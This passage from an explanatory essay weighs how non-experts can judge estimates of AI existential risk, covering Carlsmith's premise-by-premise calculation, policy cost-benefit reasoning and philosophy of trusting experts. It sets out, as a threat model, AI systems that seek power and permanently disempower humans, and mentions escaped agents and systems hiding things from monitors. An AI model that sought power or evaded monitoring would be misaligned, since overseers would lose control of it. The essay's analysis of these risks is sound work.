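If the experts instead meant that the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, then neither has any evidence against a catastrophe. Their combined Belief rises to 32% and the Plausibility to 100%. The experts gave the same two figures, 15% and 20%, in both cases, so a report that includes only those figures leaves out most of what a decision-maker needs.

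The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats 50% as neutral and counts anything below it as evidence against a catastrophe. The rule also assumes that the experts are independent. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a form of averaging, which gives a result between their two figures. Averaging will usually suit estimates of AI risk better, since so many of the experts share sources and colleagues.

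Lohn admits that the rules can produce strange results and that no single rule is always best. Experts also have less practice at estimating Belief than probability. But a listener can use the idea without the mathematics by also asking an expert how strong the evidence is that something will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

### Multiplying the steps of the argument

You can also examine a p(doom) by estimating the probability of each premise and multiplying the estimates. Carlsmith did this in 2021 for catastrophes by 2070. He estimated each probability assuming that the earlier premises are true. The other two columns show the effect of changing every figure except the last by 10 percentage points.

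| Premise | 10 points lower | Carlsmith's figure | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power would help it | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
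| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 1.8% | 5.1% | 12.0% |

Few people could say whether their confidence in one of these premises is 40% or 50%, yet differences of that size across all the premises change the answer almost sevenfold. Carlsmith's low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Someone who updates only the first premise, to 95%, because of the progress of 2026 would get 7.5%. Nate Soares reviewed the calculation in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low.

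The premises aren't independent, because one fact can make several of them more likely. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of three premises has an 80% chance of being true if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances together gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three are true is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. Someone who learned that the first premise was true should suspect that AI is hard to control and raise the second to 68%. If the second also proved true, they should raise the third to 76%. People often fail to raise the later figures enough.

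The number of steps also matters. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, and ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows that it can also raise the estimated chance of disaster. If humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and each year seems 99% safe, the chance of disaster comes to 63%.

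Harms was criticising *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The review lists five stages at which humanity might escape. It gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence, then 70% that ordinary training makes it safe, 70% that better methods do, 60% that people see a warning and shut it down, and 20% that it can't defeat humanity. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog knows about the fallacy and replies that people also make the opposite mistake, forgetting that a story with many steps can fail at any of them.

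Both mistakes are common, so it helps to do the calculation twice with different numbers of steps. Carlsmith also tried three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits he already had the first answer in mind. The product covers only one route to disaster. Bentham's Bulldog adds about 8% for other ways people might use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, three times his own figure for misaligned AI.

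### When a small probability justifies a measure

A p(doom) isn't enough to decide what to do, because the decision also depends on a measure's drawbacks and how much of the risk it removes. Suppose a law requiring safety tests and accident reports costs $50 billion worldwide, and that this money could otherwise save 50,000 lives, at $1 million each. Suppose also that delaying advanced AI by two years would lead to 2 million deaths, because new medicines would arrive later. These figures are invented. The table counts only the 8 billion people alive today and treats a catastrophe as the death of all of them.

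| Measure | Chance of catastrophe without it | Share of the risk it removes | Average lives saved | Lives lost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing law | 1% | 1% | 800,000 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Testing law | 0.1% | 1% | 80,000 | 50,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| Testing law | 0.0001% | 1% | 80 | 50,000 | No |
| Two-year delay | 1% | 10% | 8 million | 2 million | Yes |
| Two-year delay | 0.1% | 10% | 800,000 | 2 million | No |
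| Two-year delay | 10% | None | 0 | 2 million | No |

The law is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.06%. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration put the risk at about 0.1% and the worried group put it at 25%, so on these assumptions both groups should support the law, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 250. They would have more reason to argue about whether the law removes 1% of the risk. The last row shows the opposite case, in which the danger is great but the delay achieves nothing, perhaps because other countries carry on.

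In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Growiec and Prettner use a model of the whole economy to work out what a planner who cared only about human welfare would do about AI that can replace all human labour. The planner would spend heavily on safety even if the chance of catastrophe were low, and might prefer not to build such AI at all if the danger could not fall to zero. These results depend on assumed risks and preferences, and do not measure the danger.

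A low p(doom) can also make a necessary measure seem unnecessary. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of a large asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone expects a mission to deflect it, the estimated chance of disaster is close to zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the mission for that reason. Some people have a low p(doom) because they expect governments and companies to act, so their estimate is not an argument against acting.

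### Caution, delay and irreversible losses

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the existential risk is negligible. When nobody can estimate the final probability precisely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly suggests looking for measures that work under many plausible conditions. For example, better computer security protects hospitals from ordinary criminals as well as from escaped AI agents, and systems that detect new diseases early would be useful in a natural pandemic. People can support these measures without agreeing on a p(doom), although they may not be enough if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

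More expensive measures are harder to judge, but a government can end an unnecessary pause while extinction is permanent, which is a reason to lean towards caution. A delay can also allow further tests, and a year of them may show that a system is safe or reveal a fault.

But caution can do permanent harm too. If it delays a cure by a year, patients may die who would have been saved. Rules can also outlast the reason for them, and a worldwide system strict enough to stop all dangerous AI research would give whoever runs it a great deal of power. A pause is easier to defend if it has an end date and a stated test for lifting it.

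### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The table left out future generations. Including them can make almost any measure look worthwhile. If extinction would prevent a million billion future lives, then lowering its probability by one in a billion saves a million lives on average. Anyone who could describe a terrible enough disaster could then demand unlimited money to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

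This is a good objection to arguments that depend on tiny probabilities. When the probability is one in a billion, nobody can tell whether a measure makes extinction slightly less or slightly more likely, so the enormous number could count for or against the measure. Enormous benefits cause the same problem. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner may accept a real chance of extinction in return for vast wealth, but only if there is no upper limit to how much better off wealth can make people.

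The objection is much weaker when the probability isn't tiny. At 1% or even 0.1%, some measures pass the test without counting anyone who is not yet born. Bentham's Bulldog, who considers 2.6% optimistic, compares that risk to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old. Most people would refuse to get in, even if they gave no thought to future generations. A reader can guard against Pascal's wager by counting only living people and asking how the proposed measure would reduce the risk.

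### What a non-expert has to decide

Someone who can't choose between experts can give each estimate a weight and take the average. Bentham's Bulldog points out that this affects low estimates more than high ones. If you give a 90% weight to an estimate of 1%, an 8% weight to zero and a 2% weight to 30%, your average is 1.5%, because the small weight on 30% raises the average more than the larger weight on zero lowers it. Anyone could therefore raise your estimate by naming an extreme number, so a figure like Yampolskiy's should get a weight only if the argument for it justifies one.

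The exact average rarely matters for voting, because AI is one issue among many and most candidates won't propose either a total ban or no rules at all. A voter can ask what a candidate's proposal would make companies do, what it would cost and which step of the argument it would block. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% and someone with 20% may well prefer the same candidate. They are more likely to disagree about a long pause. A voter can reasonably ask supporters of a pause how they would get other countries to join, and opponents what evidence would change their minds.

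What a person should study depends more on their abilities than on p(doom). Bentham's Bulldog puts p(doom) at 2.6% but still encourages many readers to try for jobs in AI alignment, which is sensible advice for someone who would be good at the work. Someone less sure about the danger could choose computer security, public health or law, which would be useful whether or not the warnings are right.

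A 5% risk spread evenly over 50 years is about 0.1% a year, similar to the chance that a healthy forty-year-old in a rich country will die within a year. Most forty-year-olds take some precautions against that and otherwise get on with their lives. Even someone who puts the risk at 20% should keep saving for retirement, because there is an 80% chance of needing the money.

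## How far these checks can take a non-expert

The checks ask people to judge experts who know far more than they do, and philosophers disagree about whether this can work.

### Whether trust in experts is blind

Hardwig (1985) writes in *Epistemic Dependence* that he believes smoking causes lung cancer and relativity is correct, although he has no evidence of his own for either. He struggled so badly with first-year calculus that he might never be able to follow the evidence for relativity. He still thinks these beliefs are rational, because he has good reasons to think that other people have good reasons for them.

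But someone who can't follow an expert's reasons will also find it hard to tell who is an expert. Hardwig could expose an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but he would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a subtler doubt about his own doctor. He could ask other doctors, but then he would be relying on them. Hardwig called a layperson's trust "at least partially blind" in a later paper, which Goldman quotes.

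He advises deferring to experts, since even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. That works when the experts agree. When doctors disagree, he says that patients shouldn't diagnose themselves, but not which doctor they should believe.

Anderson (2011) is more hopeful in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and internet access can judge whether scientists deserve trust by looking for public signs of expertise, honesty and willingness to answer criticism. She ranks expertise on an eight-step scale, from laypeople to the leaders of a field. Her signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, quoting out of context and misrepresenting opponents.

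To show how a layperson can spot someone who ignores criticism, she imagines a person who denies evolution and says there are no fossils of intermediate forms between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to modern whales. When the denier repeats that there are no such fossils, a listener who has never heard of these animals can tell that the denier has not answered.

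Anderson's last question is whether the trustworthy experts agree. When she looked up global warming as an ordinary reader would, she found a survey of published research through Wikipedia. In that survey, 75% of papers accepted that people were causing global warming, 25% took no position and none disagreed. She advises laypeople to accept a consensus like this, and to suspend judgement where there isn't one.

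### Levy's objection

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy accepts that these are the right things to look for, but argues that novices can't use them well enough to settle a lasting dispute. He goes through Goldman's five sources to show why.

Someone who wins a debate may just be good at debating. People paid to cast doubt on climate science prepare smooth answers, and Levy expects them to come across better than any real expert who isn't also a skilled debater.

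Agreement between experts is good evidence only if they are independent enough, and outsiders can't tell how much independence is enough. Scientists have to rely on one another: a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and researchers who write a paper together often couldn't repeat each other's work. Too much reliance is groupthink, but the right amount differs between fields, and it takes a specialist to recognise it. Climate change sceptics accuse climate scientists of groupthink, and a novice can't refute them by counting how many scientists agree.

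Credentials rarely settle a long dispute because both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with those casting doubt on climate science. Both sides also accuse each other of financial motives, since researchers need grants. When they compare track records, opponents argue about what counts as a success. Levy thinks that when a record is clear, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

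A novice who judges such matters is therefore doing much the same as an expert who judges questions outside their own field, and is no more reliable. Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. People who trust well-known universities and newspapers go on to trust the scientists those institutions endorse, while people who trust other institutions check credentials and motives just as carefully and end up trusting different scientists. If the second group is wrong, more checking will not help, because the mistake lies in the sources they trusted at the start.

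### The AI dispute as a test

Anderson's scale puts Hinton, Bengio and LeCun together on the top step. Hawking would be third from the bottom because he was a scientist in another field, and Musk second from the bottom because he has a degree in physics. Yudkowsky never went to university, so he would be at the bottom with the general public, even though he has studied the danger for more than twenty years and some of the researchers above him have barely considered it. The scale gives a non-expert a reason to prefer Hinton to Musk on how AI works, but no reason to prefer Hinton to LeCun. It also has no step for expertise on whether a new technology could end humanity.

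One of Anderson's warning signs is that a scientist takes an idea to the press before taking it to other experts. Many of the best-known arguments about AI, on both sides, first appeared in books, blog posts and company reports, so a reader who applied this test strictly would have to distrust nearly everyone in the debate.

Her whale test works better. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, answered the charge of the multiple-stage fallacy instead of repeating his estimate. A layperson can see that this is a real answer without knowing whether it is a good one. The test identifies people who only repeat themselves, but the serious opponents all pass it.

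Experts have no consensus on the risk that a layperson could accept, and Field describes leading researchers' views as dramatically different. Anderson would therefore tell a layperson to suspend judgement. That is sound advice about what to believe, but it doesn't help them decide how to vote. Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 25% has no reason to act as if it were zero.

Levy's point about independence is the most serious objection to these checks. A listener can only guess how far AI experts' views depend on shared influences, and the guess could be too high or too low. The listener might give less weight to a group of worried experts because one organisation funded much of their work, but physicists also share teachers, journals and funders, and nobody dismisses their agreement about gravity for that reason.

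### Replies to Levy

Levy asks whether a novice can settle a whole dispute, which is a very high standard. The dispute about AI contains many smaller claims, and a novice can settle some of them, such as Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars. Those forecasts also count against Levy's view that people have already taken any clear track record into account. Anyone can look up the dates Musk missed, yet newspapers still report each new forecast.

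A second difficulty for Levy is explaining where people's first trust comes from. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte built a computer model, using real people's probability judgements as data, in which nobody is labelled an expert at the start. Each simulated person gradually gives more weight to those who outperform them. The simulated communities learned whom to trust, and learned faster when members shared information about reputations. So trust can grow from experience without blind deference. But people can only learn this way by seeing whose judgements turn out right, and with extinction they won't see that in time to learn from it.

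Outsiders may also be able to check for groupthink. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) describes three tests from the philosopher Boaz Miller. Experts' agreement is more likely to reflect knowledge if they share standards of evidence, if several kinds of evidence support the conclusion, and if the experts come from varied backgrounds. The worried AI researchers have fairly varied backgrounds, as the AI Impacts survey showed, but much of their case is a single chain of reasoning. The whole field fails the test of shared standards, because the two sides disagree about how far to trust long theoretical arguments.

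Johnny Brennan, a philosopher whose 2020 paper Levy discusses, suggests that novices should examine their own judgement as well as the experts'. For example, a reader who dismisses LeCun's old opinions because Meta paid him can ask whether they also discount Amodei's. A reader who forgives Hinton's forecast about radiologists can ask whether they would forgive the same error in a sceptic. Readers may discover a double standard this way, but they won't learn which side is right. The people who most need to examine their judgement may also be the least inclined to do so.

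In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy doubts that such training achieves much, because people already filter what they hear for competence and motive. His critics had described a cult leader who predicts the end of the world on a certain date and invents an excuse when the day passes. Levy agrees that followers should be critical, but he rejects a rule of distrusting anyone who seems to explain away a failure, because climate sceptics accuse scientists of doing this by saying "climate change" instead of "global warming". He wants laypeople to be very slow to decide that an expert is wrong, and never to do so without help from other experts.

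That is too strict for dated forecasts. A layperson can see without help that hospitals still employed radiologists when Hinton's deadlines passed. It is harder to judge whether his later explanation was fair, and Levy's caution makes sense there.

Skipper's *The Humility Heuristic* offers a simpler rule: people worth trusting admit what they don't know. Hawking did so in Lisbon, and Hubinger did when he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The rule is useful, but people can fake modesty. Time cites the philosopher K. R. Harris, who warns that charlatans on social media often make a show of open-mindedness and courage, while real experts may refuse to debate them.

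*Judging Expert Trustworthiness* distinguishes trusting what experts tell us from trusting what they recommend. A hospital could have believed everything Hinton said about image recognition and still ignored his advice to stop training radiologists. Similarly, someone can accept an AI researcher's account of how models behave without accepting the researcher's view on a pause.

### How the public responds to warnings

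People who are good at weighing expert arguments should find stronger arguments more persuasive. The available experiments don't fully test whether people do this.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, a 35-minute conversation in which the host raised objections, and audience questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their median estimate of the existential risk, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest did not change them.

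Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and this group's confidence also rose the most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. One would expect this result if Soares had a good argument that was new to the audience, but also if he were a persuasive speaker with a bad one, so it can't help anyone decide between the two. The study had no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote it. It would be more informative to have a similar audience hear an equally skilled sceptic and see whether their estimates fell by as much. Until someone tries that, a person who leaves such a talk feeling surer should probably wait to hear an opponent's reply.

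The study also compares its audience with two polls about the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the people who came to hear him agreed with the statement, compared with 70% of 1,001 American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Agreeing with the statement, like signing it, doesn't show that someone thinks extinction is likely.

Larger experiments have tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants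 then rated several possible effects of AI.

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gives some support to the complaint. But that drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if all were false.

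In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make the public forget about immediate harms, but they don't show whether politicians and charities neglect those harms after years of such headlines.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend that campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. That may well be effective, but the finding is about how to persuade people, not about how large the risk is. If campaigners take the advice, the public will hear less about extinction, but this won't mean that experts have become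 less worried.

### Journalists, official reports and citizens' panels

Most people hear from experts through journalists, who often cannot verify what the experts say either. Time admits this, and cites scholars who call journalists' reliance on experts "at least partly blind", almost exactly Hardwig's phrase. Reporters can avoid vouching for a claim by quoting it. The sentence "Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20%" is accurate whether or not his estimate is sound. But reporters still have to judge whom to quote. Two Austrian newspapers mostly chose qualified experts during the Covid-19 pandemic, but many of those experts made statements well outside their own fields.

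Journalists are most useful for the things they can check. They can obtain a court transcript, find a company's registration or ask several employees the same question. They are less useful for judging disputes between experts. When the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter alongside Hawking, readers learned that somebody disagreed, but not how many researchers were on each side. Zvi Reich, a media scholar whom Time interviewed, suggests that journalists keep a "shadow board" of trusted experts from many fields to advise them. A reader can do something similar by following one careful writer on each side of the dispute.

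An official scientific report has an advantage over a newspaper because many specialists have to agree on the wording. Anderson counts such reports as evidence of a consensus. On AI, the closest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report. Its chair, Bengio, is one of the best-known people warning about the danger, so a reader should check which sceptics took part and how the report describes their disagreement. Such reports are probably most reliable on what researchers have measured and least reliable on how likely disaster is, where the agreed wording may hide very different opinions.

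A citizens' panel gives ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, time to question witnesses and discuss what they hear. Its members can put one expert's objection directly to another, which a newspaper reader can't do. But the organisers choose the witnesses, and the members are still novices, so Levy's doubts about polished debaters apply to them too. A panel would be better at deciding how much risk is acceptable in return for new medicines, or how much freedom to give up for safety. Time points out that during the pandemic, epidemiologists knew more than other people about slowing a virus but had no special knowledge of how to weigh freedom against illness and death.

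Levy puts more hope in institutions than in better-trained novices. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, societies developed trade associations and laws to replace personal reputation. He wants similar institutions for knowledge, so that the signs of trustworthiness people already look for match real reliability. Laws that make AI companies report accidents, and outside evaluators who can publish criticism, are early attempts at this. They help even laypeople who never read the reports, because a company that expects scrutiny has more reason to be accurate.

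### Asking a chatbot

A reader can also ask a chatbot whether AI threatens humanity, but the company that made it is usually a party to the dispute. Outsiders can rarely tell how the company's training affects the chatbot's answer, which could overstate or understate the danger. Asking a competitor's chatbot as well helps less than it seems to, because the two were probably trained on much of the same text.

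Levy mentions that he has little hope of understanding how a language model works but can easily see when ChatGPT has broken down. Noticing such failures is a fair way to judge a chatbot on questions where its mistakes are visible. But someone who trusts its estimate of extinction risk because it has been reliable on recipes and tax forms would not be able to see whether that estimate was wrong.

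A chatbot's answer also depends on how the question is worded. A user who asks why AI is dangerous will mostly get reasons why it is. It is better to ask for the strongest case on each side and the original source of every quotation. The user should then open each source, because chatbots sometimes invent them. Chatbots are well suited to explaining a term, finding a transcript or checking a calculation, which the user can repeat on a calculator without trusting OpenAI or Anthropic.

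### What a layperson can establish, estimate and leave to others

Without trusting any AI expert, a layperson can find out what Hawking said and what the interviewer had asked him, when Musk registered his company, whether a forecast's date has passed, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Other questions require trust only in people and tools outside the dispute, such as the program that checks a mathematical proof.

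A layperson can also confirm that experts really do disagree about AI. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, refused to give pregnant women with HIV the drug AZT, citing a large scientific literature on its dangers. The sociologist Harry Collins, whom Time interviewed, says that anyone who could search a medical database would have seen that the papers against AZT were old and very few. A similar search on AI finds recent work by leading researchers on both sides.

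A non-expert still has to estimate how far a warning should change their opinion, how much the experts have copied from one another, and whether governments would act in time. An honest estimate of the overall risk will be a wide range, and two careful people may reach different ranges without either making a mistake. How much risk is worth taking depends partly on values, and people shouldn't leave that part of the decision to specialists.

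A non-expert lacks the skills and access to investigate whether a training method gives a system the goals its makers intended, whether a company's monitoring would catch a system that was hiding something, or how much a model could help a trained biologist. On these questions, Hardwig's advice to defer is right. But he adds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. For monitoring, that person may work at Anthropic or METR. There may be no such person for the question of whether people could keep control of a superintelligence, because no one has ever built one.
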